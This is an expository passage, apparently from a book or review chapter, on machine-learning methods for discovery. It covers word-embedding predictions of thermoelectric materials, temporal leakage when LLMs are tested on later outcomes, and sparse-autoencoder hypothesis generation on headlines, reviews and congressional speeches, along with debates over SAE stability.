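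This is a fairly faithful account of the model, since the similarities in the graph come from the same embeddings as the ranking. It also helps a chemist, who can check whether CsAgGa₂Se₄ has a suitable band gap. But it does not establish that the material works, or why it would. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) retells how the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder to blood viscosity, while another reported that fish oil lowers viscosity. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help patients, and experiments later supported the idea. Each link in his chain is a claim about the body, whereas a link from "photovoltaic applications" to "thermoelectric" shows only that authors use the words in similar contexts.

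Word2vec does not account for negation. It associates a compound with the word "thermoelectric" whether an abstract reports that the compound is a good thermoelectric or a poor one. Tshitoyan and colleagues thought this did limited harm because abstracts mostly report positive results, but they expected more trouble with full papers.

A ranking can change solely because authors mention two things together more often. *Toward the design of ultrahigh-entropy alloys via mining six million texts* describes an experiment in which researchers made one alloy's name appear ten times as often beside another's. The first alloy rose 13 places in the ranking of similarity to the second.

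The choice of training papers matters too. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, trained embeddings separately on chemistry, physics and materials-science papers, and found that the nearest neighbours of the same chemical element differed substantially. But when they combined the embeddings of a compound's elements and fed them to a regression, it predicted the compound's stability about equally well whichever papers they had used. A regression can learn to find the same information in a different arrangement, but a list of neighbouring words changes with the arrangement, so anyone who wants to check an explanation based on such a list needs to know the training corpus.

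### Later papers also measure attention

A hit in the dated test means that somebody later studied the material as a thermoelectric. They may have done so because it works, or because it resembled what their laboratory was already working on. This matters especially given the researchers' aim. Coauthor Anubhav Jain said in a Berkeley Lab press release that the algorithm could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". A good material does not count as a hit in a test based on later papers if nobody goes on to study it.

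Sourati and Evans measured how much researchers' attention contributes. They repeated the test on the same 1.5 million abstracts, with predictions from 2001 and hits counted up to 2018. They replaced most of the text with a network linking each paper's authors to the materials and properties it mentioned. A program took random walks through the network, for example from a property to a paper, then to an author, then to a material in that author's other work. The predictions for "thermoelectric" were the materials that walks from that word often reached. Across three energy-related properties, the network's predictions were on average about twice as precise as those from Word2vec.

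Information about who worked on what explains only part of the gain. The network still did much better than Word2vec when the walks skipped the authors, perhaps because it left out vague words that only add noise. But other results point clearly to the role of researchers' attention. The greater the overlap between researchers who had written about a property and those who had written about a material, the sooner someone reported the two together. The network could also predict who would report them. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectrics, 40 percent published such a discovery within a year.

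In the same study, Sourati and Evans counted a predicted COVID-19 treatment as a hit if it entered a clinical trial. By the end of 2020, 38 percent of the drugs their best method predicted had entered trials, compared with 10 percent for the method based on text alone. Entering a trial shows that doctors thought a drug was worth testing, not that it works, and many such drugs fail.

Vague predictions can score even better. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested AI-generated research questions in astronomy against later papers. Those papers addressed 92 to 98 percent of one system's questions, whatever the cutoff year, but the questions were so broad that they scored about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity. Predicting a specific chemical formula at least avoids this problem.

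Scoring candidates by something other than publication is one way to avoid the problem of attention. Sourati and Evans adjusted their method to favour materials that were plausible given the text but remote from the people studying the property. As the predictions moved further from those researchers, the share that anyone later published fell quickly, while the average calculated quality held up much longer. For thermoelectrics, average quality, measured by calculated power factor, rose markedly. This suggests that scientists overlook good candidates. However, calculated power factors had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with measured ones in the 2019 study, so they can justify an experiment but not replace it.

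### Why the test is harder with LLMs

Word2vec is small enough to train from scratch for every cutoff year. Most researchers can't afford to retrain an LLM, so they have to use one that someone else trained on more recent text. If they ask it to predict thermoelectrics from the literature of 2008, it may name CuGaTe₂ because it was trained on the 2012 paper on it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this "temporal knowledge leakage", where the model recalls an outcome and appears to have predicted it. Telling the model to disregard later knowledge does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model's forecasts may still benefit from later facts even when its written reasoning contains none.

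*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) estimates how much current models recall. Fezzi gave four LLMs the designs of 675 late-stage cancer trials, without the title, registry number or number of patients. Depending on the model, they returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43 to 69 percent of the trials, which nobody could guess from a design. Fezzi also asked for the probability that each trial would run to completion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked a random completed trial above a random stopped one 84 percent of the time. It did so 65 percent of the time on 136 other trials, whose final status the registry recorded only after the model's training cutoff of December 1, 2025.

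Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later trials differ in kind and may be harder to predict. If Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-5.5 because it remembered outcomes, its lead should have been largest on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs, since its cutoff is later. Its lead was smallest on those trials. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison relies on 43 trials that ended after both cutoffs, only nine of which had stopped early.

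Leaks can also come from the researcher's own data. For a trial that stopped early, the registry lists how many patients had enrolled by then, so a number that looks like planned enrollment reveals the outcome. Fezzi found that the ratio of actual to planned enrollment alone ranked completed trials above stopped ones about 76 percent of the time.

Testing a model on later outcomes requires a reliable cutoff date, and developers do not always provide one. DeepSeek gives no cutoff date for the model Fezzi tested. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had to argue indirectly that leakage was unlikely, because the cutoff date of its main model, Qwen3, is not public. *InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific problems, used estimated cutoff dates for some models.

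A model's stated training cutoff can also be misleading for a particular subject. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied models that process statements and minutes from the US central bank. In the training data of one of them, OLMo-2, the bank's texts end in November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. The error is harmless, since the model was trained on less than its cutoff implies, but it could be found only because the training data are open and searchable.

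Asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for such a search. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked each of five models about ten recent papers by title. No model recognised any of them, but the researchers conceded that a model might still have learned the methods or seen a paraphrase. Arunkumar and colleagues found that statistical scores meant to detect training texts mostly sorted texts by period and type. They recommend comparing a model with others that cannot know the answer. When asked whether growth in a given quarter had been above 2 percent, models trained only on earlier text scored up to 0.64 on a scale where guessing should give 0.5, because some periods had more growth than others.

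The most direct solution is to repeat what Tshitoyan and colleagues did. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of 13 language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text from that year or earlier. Its developers also rebuilt the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, to keep out later vocabulary. These models turn text into embeddings and are much smaller than leading LLMs, so a test on them does not show what those LLMs can do. Old documents can also contain newer text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks models trained on historical text against 2,344 dated events, partly because a modern account of an event may have entered the training data.

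Researchers can test the newest LLMs on results published after the models' release. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a biology test that they can renew every month from the abstracts of such papers. This avoids relying on a model's stated cutoff, though a finding may have circulated earlier as a preprint. Models that search the literature are allowed to retrieve only older papers. Another LLM writes the questions from the abstracts and grades the answers, so a plausible mechanism that differs from the published one scores badly even if it is also true.

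### How many falsehoods come with a discovery

Even if the dates are sound and the model cannot have seen the answer, it will still produce false statements along with true ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two are related, starting from facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the net, the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at about 20 percent. In text, many facts seen only once are likewise a sign that many true facts are still missing.

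In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this estimate to show that a model whose probabilities fit its data must produce falsehoods at about that rate or higher. Their assumptions treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which left almost no room for discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues added a frontier of candidates that the training data make plausible without settling. If a candidate on the frontier is true with probability p, then

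expected discoveries per falsehood = p ÷ (1 − p).

If each candidate a model proposes has probability p of being correct, then at p = 0.5 we should expect one discovery for each false prediction. At p = 0.9 we should expect nine, but these discoveries will be modest because the data had already nearly established them. At p = 0.1 we should expect nine false predictions for each discovery. If the candidates have different probabilities, the expected ratio lies between the ratios for the least and most likely candidates.

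This counts only statements on the frontier. If 40 of a model's 100 new statements lie outside it, where almost everything is false, and half of the other 60 are true, the result is about 30 discoveries and 70 falsehoods. The total number of discoveries also depends on the facts seen once. Leaving aside corrections for sample size and for how badly the model's probabilities fit the data, Uzunoglu and colleagues proved that

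a × (1 − r) × m ≤ probability of a discovery ≤ b × m,

where m is the share of training examples that are facts seen once, a and b are the lowest and highest probabilities on the frontier, and r is the share of new statements outside it. With m at 0.2, a and b both at 0.5 and r at 0.4, between 6 and 10 percent of the model's statements should be discoveries.

The researchers trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b (knowledge cutoff June 2024) and gemma-3-12b-it (August 2024), on the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database of calculated material properties. They tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each model received the elements, the desired properties and the crystal's geometry without the atoms' identities, and had to name the exact formula. The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and varied how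 many had a combination of elements that occurred only once. As that share rose from none to all, the proportion of materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3 to 27.8 percent.

The geometry came from the material the model had to name, so a chemist looking for an unknown compound would not have it. Without the geometry, the figures fell to 13.9 and 20.6 percent, but the gain was about the same. The effect also persisted when the researchers held the number of different element combinations constant. It disappeared when they trained on the same examples three or five times, which made the models' probabilities fit less well, as the theory predicts.

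In genomics, the models had to propose a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would alter its activity by stated amounts in three types of human cell. The researchers held back part of a data set released in October 2024, after both cutoffs. Here a sequence counted as seen once if no other training example overlapped it by more than 150 letters. The number of discoveries again rose with the share of such sequences.

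These experiments support the link between facts seen once and discoveries more strongly than they support the exchange rate between discoveries and falsehoods. Discoveries and falsehoods rose together on unseen materials from the same 2024 version of the database. On the later materials, where nearly every answer was new to begin with, discoveries rose while falsehoods fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues also concede that the probabilities on the frontier are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet calculate the exchange rate for a real field.

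It is also uncertain how new the targets were. A formula can enter a database years after it was first described, as with the 48 materials found outside the 2019 corpus. The researchers showed that the later materials were less predictable to the original models than the earlier ones. But the later materials also contained a different mix of elements. Arunkumar and colleagues' results also suggest caution in treating such scores as evidence that a model has not seen a text.

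The trade-off applies to a model that guesses from its training data. Laboratory tests can improve on it by removing false candidates, as Lean rejects faulty proofs, but each test takes work and money. Once a laboratory has made a material and measured the property, Duede's argument applies, and nobody has to follow the model's computation. The context words can help a chemist choose what to test, but the measurement can support the finding without them.

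Researchers need to know which texts a model was trained on and when they were published. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the model predicted a material or repeated a paper, and they cannot use its past hit rate to judge its predictions about untested materials. If the developer will not disclose this information, researchers can test the model by publishing its predictions before anyone has made the measurements.

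## News headlines and political speeches: turning embeddings into named concepts

The materials model only had to choose among chemical formulas, and a chemist knows from a formula exactly what to make. An editor who wonders why readers click on one headline and ignore another has no such list of candidates. The reason might be a word, a tone or a type of story, and the editor may never have thought of it. The headline's embedding probably contains the relevant information, but the editor can't interpret any single number in it.

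In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present HypotheSAEs, a method that turns embeddings into short descriptions, such as "asks a question directly to the reader", which researchers can test on held-out data. A sparse autoencoder splits the embeddings into features, a regression picks the features that predict the outcome, and an LLM describes each selected feature in words.

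### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to rebuild its own input. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the input as closely as possible. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have more features than there are numbers in the input, but only a few can be active (nonzero) for any one text. Peng and colleagues justify this design by noting that a collection of texts may cover a vast number of concepts, while a single sentence contains very few. A network that has to rebuild every embedding from a handful of features does well if each feature stands for something that recurs across many texts. In practice, many features match a concept that people can recognise.

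Movva and colleagues took embeddings of 1,536 numbers from a closed OpenAI model. For an embedding x, their SAE computes the features z and the rebuilt embedding x̂ as follows:

z = ReLU(TopK(E × (x − a) + b))

x̂ = D × z + a

Here E and D are tables of weights, and a and b are lists of constants. E gives every feature a raw score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. D contains one direction in the embedding space for each feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the average reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between x and x̂.

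Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (0.9, 0.4), the SAE has four features, and k is 2. The encoder gives raw scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and TopK keeps the two scores of 0.5. If the directions of those two features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constants are zero, the decoder returns 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.8, 0.4). The loss for this text is 0.1², or 0.01. This calculation doesn't use clicks, so the SAE learns features of headlines whether or not they relate to clicks.

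The researcher chooses the total number of features and the number that can be active at once, and these choices determine how specific the features are. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with restaurant reviews. An SAE with 16 features might have one that responds to any mention of price. With 32 features, it might have one for high prices and another for low prices. If eight can be active at once instead of four, it might also have one for exclamation marks. They tried many combinations and kept those whose features best predicted the outcome on validation data separate from the final test. They ended up with 4,096 features for political speeches, 1,024 for restaurant reviews, and 288 for headlines, where they combined two small SAEs.

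### Choosing features and naming them

Most of these features have little to do with the outcome. To find the ones that do, Movva and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the outcome y from the features, with a weight β for each feature. The regression minimises

average of (y − predicted y)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all β).

The added term is called an L1 penalty. Every nonzero weight increases it, so a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that increase. A larger λ eliminates more features, and the researchers adjusted λ until exactly 20 were left. For outcomes with two values, such as a speaker's party, they used the equivalent penalty in a logistic regression.

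At this point the researchers had 20 columns of numbers that predicted the outcome, but no readable hypothesis. For each column, or feature, they gave an LLM, GPT-4o, ten texts in which the feature was strongly active and ten in which it was only weakly active, and asked it to describe something present in the first group and absent from the second. They did this three times per feature, with different example texts, to get three candidate names. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each name fitted each of 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts. The researchers kept the name for which these judgements agreed best with the feature's activity.

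*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common alternative way to check a name, in which an LLM is given only the name and predicts where in a new text the feature will be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity measures how faithful the name is. When Movva and colleagues tried a related correlation-based score, the names selected with it predicted outcomes about as well as those selected with their own score.

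The choice of example texts affects how broad a feature's name is. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, examples from the top tenth by activation led to names such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responded to European leaders in general. Examples from the top fifth gave broader names. Movva and colleagues concede that whether a name is too specific is a judgement call that depends on the researcher's needs.

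GPT-4o was not shown the outcomes while it was naming features. Even if it remembered which headlines had won, it could hardly use that knowledge to describe what ten headlines had in common, so prior knowledge is a less serious problem here than in the materials research. However, an LLM labelling whether a speech criticises Republicans may still recognise the speaker, which could influence its answer in doubtful cases.

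### What a faithful name guarantees

A feature can predict clicks well while its name predicts nothing, if the name describes the wrong thing. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much prediction the naming step can lose. They measure prediction by separation, the difference between the average outcome of texts that have a property and the average outcome of texts that lack it. The 15-point difference in breakdown rates between washing machines with and without a noise after a repair was a separation of 0.15. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

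separation of the name ≥ separation of the feature − δ,

where

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) ÷ (the smaller of the share of texts that do not fit the name and the share in which the feature is inactive).

Precision is the share of texts fitting a feature's name in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of texts with the feature active that fit the name. A name that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

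Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.20, its name has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.95, and the denominator is 0.9. Then δ is 0.10 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and the name must have a separation of at least 0.09. If precision is 0.70 instead, δ is 0.30 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. This is more than the feature's separation, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the name's separation.

The proof depends on how much an average can change. With a precision of 0.90, the feature is inactive in a tenth of the texts that fit the name. Since every outcome lies between 0 and 1, replacing a tenth of a group can change its average by at most 0.10. The texts that do not fit the name are about nine times as numerous, so the same mistakes can change their average by only about 0.01, and the two changes add up to the 0.11.

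This is a worst case, and a name with poor precision may still predict well. It may even predict better than its feature, because δ limits the difference in both directions. But the theorem will often be too weak to vouch for a particular name. On restaurant reviews, the median score of the best name out of ten candidates was 0.79 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The smaller of the two can't be above F1, so δ for such a name would be at least 0.21. The headline concepts that passed the final test had separations between 0.09 and 0.26, and for features of about that strength a δ of 0.21 leaves little or nothing. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured F1 on strongly and weakly active texts only, while the theorem concerns all texts.)

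An experiment by Movva and colleagues gives more direct evidence that faithful names matter. They took 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings, had the LLM propose ten names for each, and compared the best-scoring name with the worst. On held-out reviews, the best names together accounted for 76 percent of the variation in ratings, against 61 percent for the worst. The best name also predicted more than the worst for 17 of the 20 features. One feature's best name, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", accounted for 10 percent of the variation by itself. Its worst name, which referred more vaguely to restaurants responding to a complaint, accounted for 0.3 percent, so testing only that name would have made the feature seem useless.

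### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues first tested the method on cases where they knew the right answer. They marked Wikipedia articles in any of the five most common topics as positive, and checked whether the method could recover those topics. It found two exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. The other three hypotheses were slightly too broad or too narrow. One was about New York State highways, when the actual topic was roads throughout the northeastern United States.

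The researchers then compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on three real data sets. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics, which an LLM then labels. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has an LLM name the network's units, keeping a name only if it improves prediction. HypoGeniC prompts an LLM for hypotheses using examples with their outcomes, then prompts it for new ones using the examples whose outcomes were predicted incorrectly from the earlier ones. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per data set. GPT-4o-mini labelled the held-out texts for every hypothesis, and the researchers entered all 20 sets of labels into one regression. A hypothesis passed if its weight differed significantly from zero, using a threshold adjusted for the 20 tests.

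| Method | Hypotheses that passed, out of 60 | Headlines (AUC) | Restaurant reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUC) | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | $11.02 |

AUC measures how well the aftershock predictions do, and random guessing scores 0.5. R² is the share of variation in the ratings that the hypotheses account for.

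The headlines came from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing articles, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. From each experiment, the researchers took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and predicted which was which. Some headlines appeared in more than one experiment, so the researchers kept any headline used in training out of the held-out data. One concept associated with more clicks was "mentions situations or behaviors that evoke discomfort or embarrassment". Questions to the reader and initiatives that help a community were associated with fewer clicks.

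Earlier researchers had found that negative words increase clicks and positive words reduce them. The 15 concepts from HypotheSAEs are more specific. Adding them to five hand-checked hypotheses from an earlier LLM study of the same data raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, a difference in clicks between two headlines for the same article is an effect of the headline. The part of the headline that caused the difference is less certain. Upworthy did not randomize mentions of surprise, and headlines that mention it may also be longer or vaguer than the alternatives. An editor could test the effect of mentioning surprise by writing pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

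The speeches came from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, and the task was to predict the speaker's party. An earlier study had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of those phrases gave an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues produced 100 hypotheses, of which 33 passed, and adding these to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 remained significant when the regression also included the phrase counts. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret than the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but a reader can't tell from it whether they were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

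A concept can pass this test and still be uninteresting. In the list of 20, the concept most strongly associated with Republicans was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation of 0.30. Members use it to move routine business along, and Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so it probably reflects who was running the proceedings more than what Republicans believed. In a study of ideology, it would be a spurious predictor of party. It passed on held-out speeches because those came from the same Congress. Another concept, about economic growth, passed with a separation of only 0.01, because the regression tests what a concept adds to the other 19, not how well it separates the parties by itself. Another result, that Democrats more often criticised the Bush administration's handling of the Iraq war, will surprise few people.

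A researcher can deal with the procedural phrases by changing the selection step. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that this step works with any statistical model, so the regression can also control for background variables that the researcher names. For the speeches, one such variable could be whether the speaker was managing the debate. This helps only with variables the researcher has thought of, but she can look for candidates in the first list of hypotheses.

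On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues answer that HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses only restate the rating, as in "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This is fair, since a restaurant owner learns nothing from hearing that disappointed customers give low ratings. But some of the same criticism applies to the HypotheSAEs list, which includes enthusiastic exclamation marks, mediocre food, and several overlapping descriptions of bad service. Its more informative entries are about specific problems such as dishonest business practices and food poisoning. Reviews that mentioned food poisoning gave 2.3 stars fewer on average, but they were too rare to account for more than 2 percent of the variation in ratings. A measure of overall prediction therefore gives little weight to one of the findings an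 owner would most want to know about.

Movva and colleagues also measured how much predictive signal was lost at each step. On headlines, most of the loss came when the SAE replaced the embeddings, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train a better one. On reviews, most of the loss came when names replaced features. The names may have been imperfect, GPT-4o-mini may have labelled some reviews wrongly, or yes-or-no labels may have been too coarse. On speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 features, so more than 20 concepts were probably predictive.

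HypotheSAEs costs little to run because it makes few LLM queries. One pass through the SAE gives the values of all the features for a text, so the LLM only has to name the 20 selected features and check those names. NLParam and HypoGeniC query an LLM about every training text, so their costs grow with the amount of data. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and NLParam about 15 hours, even though those two used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training excerpts. BERTopic cost even less, but HypotheSAEs can match its cost by accepting the first name for each feature without checking it. On the speeches, skipping the check reduced the number of hypotheses that passed only from 15 to 14.

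### Do sparse autoencoders do anything that simpler methods cannot?

Around the same time, other researchers were losing confidence in SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 detection tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight LLM, then trained some classifiers on the numbers that make up the model's internal state and others on SAE features computed from those numbers.

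The researchers then considered choosing, for each task, whichever method did best on validation data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options made the results slightly worse on average, and they would have been chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks. SAEs did not help when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some of the training labels were wrong. They also performed poorly when the data changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

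Kantamneni and colleagues also found that some automatic names were wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was named "names of researchers and scientific authors". According to Peng and colleagues, a second large study found that prompting an LLM worked better than SAEs both for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output towards a chosen concept. After these results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

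Peng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on HypotheSAEs, reply that these studies tested the wrong task for judging SAEs as tools of discovery. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. If she can already name it, she can train a classifier or ask an LLM, and SAE features are at a disadvantage because they never rebuild the original numbers perfectly. In discovery, she doesn't know which concept to supply, and an SAE gives her a list of candidates. The concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher didn't know that it was related to clicks.

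Girrbach and Akata (2026) support this distinction mathematically in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. They describe a topic model in which each text's embedding is a sum of many small contributions from different topics, and show that, under certain assumptions, training an SAE amounts to finding the most probable topics. They conclude that features are best understood as themes, which are good for exploring a collection of texts but not necessarily for controlling a model. If they are right, SAEs may share the weakness that Chang and colleagues found in older topic models, and some themes that help rebuild embeddings may mean little to a reader.

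The reply is strongest on the reliability of positive findings, because the final test uses the concept's name and not the SAE. If the "Italy" feature had turned up in a study of what predicts book sales, the researchers would have relied on its wrong name and looked for the names of scientists. They would probably have found no relation with sales and dropped the idea, missing a discovery about Italy. Testing the name therefore protects against false discoveries but not missed ones, so a null result doesn't show that there was nothing to find.

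It is less clear that finding unknown concepts requires an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find two flaws in their data that they had not been looking for. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature was active on sentences that were labelled grammatical but were mostly ungrammatical. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responded to punctuation separated the two groups well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later found that an ordinary classifier would have led them to both discoveries. For the punctuation, they ran the classifier on millions of words of other text and looked at where it responded most strongly.

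This counts against the claim that such discoveries require an SAE. But an ordinary classifier combines all the predictive cues into a single score, so inspecting it tends to reveal the most important one. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE can separate many independent cues of differing importance, which is what an editor needs to find 15 different reasons why headlines succeed.

LLMs are a more serious alternative, since they can read texts and propose differences themselves. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on discovery tasks in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. To find how two sets of texts differ, they counted how often each SAE feature was active in each set and looked for the largest differences. When they applied this to chatbot answers, they found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more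 often than nine other leading models. Another LLM checked each proposed difference by reading the answers. The differences found with SAEs were larger on average than those proposed by LLMs alone, and the LLM methods cost two to eight times as much.

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while an LLM that read the whole collection found them only on some attempts, depending on the order of the texts. These comparisons mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, and Movva and colleagues used still older models. Current LLMs are much stronger, so the difference in quality may have narrowed. The difference in cost will probably last longer, because an SAE needs to process each text only once, after which researchers can compare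 any groups of texts.

Jiang and colleagues also distrusted the automatic names, because some were bad. Before summarising the differences between chatbots, they had an LLM rename the 200 features with the largest differences.

### Would another run find the same concepts?

Training an SAE starts with random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data from the same model and changed only the seed. In one case, only 30 percent of about 131,000 features appeared under different seeds. SAEs that keep the k largest activations, as HypotheSAEs does, were less stable than an older type. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's internal state, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

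Two researchers studying the same headlines with the same method could therefore end up with different lists of hypotheses. How much this matters depends on which features change. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's internal state and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. But they still reflected some consistent structure, because groups of them often covered the same small region of the space in every run, even though each run divided that region differently.

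This is fairly reassuring for discovery, since a regression that looks for predictive features may tend to choose stable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance to a language model, not to clicks or votes, and a rare detail of wording can matter greatly for a particular outcome.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation of why some features persist. They assume that each text's embedding is the sum of a few basic features, which they call atoms, drawn from a fixed set. Under further assumptions about how atoms occur together, they prove that an SAE too small to represent every atom will still recover the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will recover more. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might invent one word for both, but would then struggle to describe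 a tree on its own. With a large enough vocabulary, it is more efficient to have a word for each.

The researchers tested the theory's predictions on embeddings of whole texts, the kind of input HypotheSAEs uses. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 90 million texts. About 70 percent of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. When they trained SAEs on different collections of texts, between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 percent.

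Larger SAEs also separated some concepts that smaller ones had combined in a single feature. In the SAE with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had separate features for these. An LLM asked to name the mixed feature might have labeled it "transform", which would have been a poor hypothesis.

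These results are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, but they don't show that the headline concepts are stable. Movva and colleagues trained their headline SAEs on roughly 14,000 headlines, far fewer than the 90 million texts in the large study. According to the theory, features persist if they are common in the training data, so a rare but important concept could still appear in one run and not in the next. Even in the large study, about 30 percent of the features in the medium-sized SAE had no match in at least one larger SAE.

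Better training may make features more consistent between runs. An ordinary SAE calculates its features in a single step, and in *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspected that errors in this step lead different runs to learn different features. Their method instead searches for the best combination of features for each input before it updates the decoder. On artificial data, where they knew the true features, it recovered them almost perfectly. On two image models and two small language models, features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical directions. This was 17.6 percent above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. Agreement on how active each feature was on a given input improved more, by 35.9 percent over the average and 13.3 percent over the best. The method takes more computation to train,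 and Choi and colleagues have not shown that it works on models with billions of parameters. They also note that consistency does not prove correctness, since several runs could learn the same wrong features.

Instability doesn't undermine a hypothesis that has passed a test on held-out data. If headlines that mention surprise get more clicks, this remains true whether or not the next SAE has a feature for surprise. But instability undermines claims about the whole list of concepts, such as that these 15 are the main reasons people click, or that humour is irrelevant because no feature for it appeared. Researchers who want to make such claims should train several SAEs and report which concepts recur. They should do this before looking at the held-out data, because someone who keeps retraining until a striking hypothesis passes will eventually find one that passes by luck.

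A concept found this way counts as knowledge about headlines or speeches only if its name is faithful enough to keep the signal that the feature contained. Researchers therefore have to test the name itself on texts that were not used to produce it. Others can check the result if they have the concept's exact wording, the held-out texts with their labels, and the version and instructions of the LLM that labelled them. They don't need access to the embedding model or an understanding of how it works. The SAE, its settings and its seed matter to anyone who wants to repeat the search or claim that it missed nothing important.

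## Survey answers and child-protection notes: how much is explained and how much is chance

A concept that passes a test on held-out headlines is probably related to clicks. An editor with a list of 15 such concepts may also want to know how much of the pattern they explain and, if a method proposed thousands of candidates, how many made the list by chance. Two collections of text help answer these questions: notes by child-protection investigators in Michigan, and American households' explanations of the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

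### Measuring what a list leaves out

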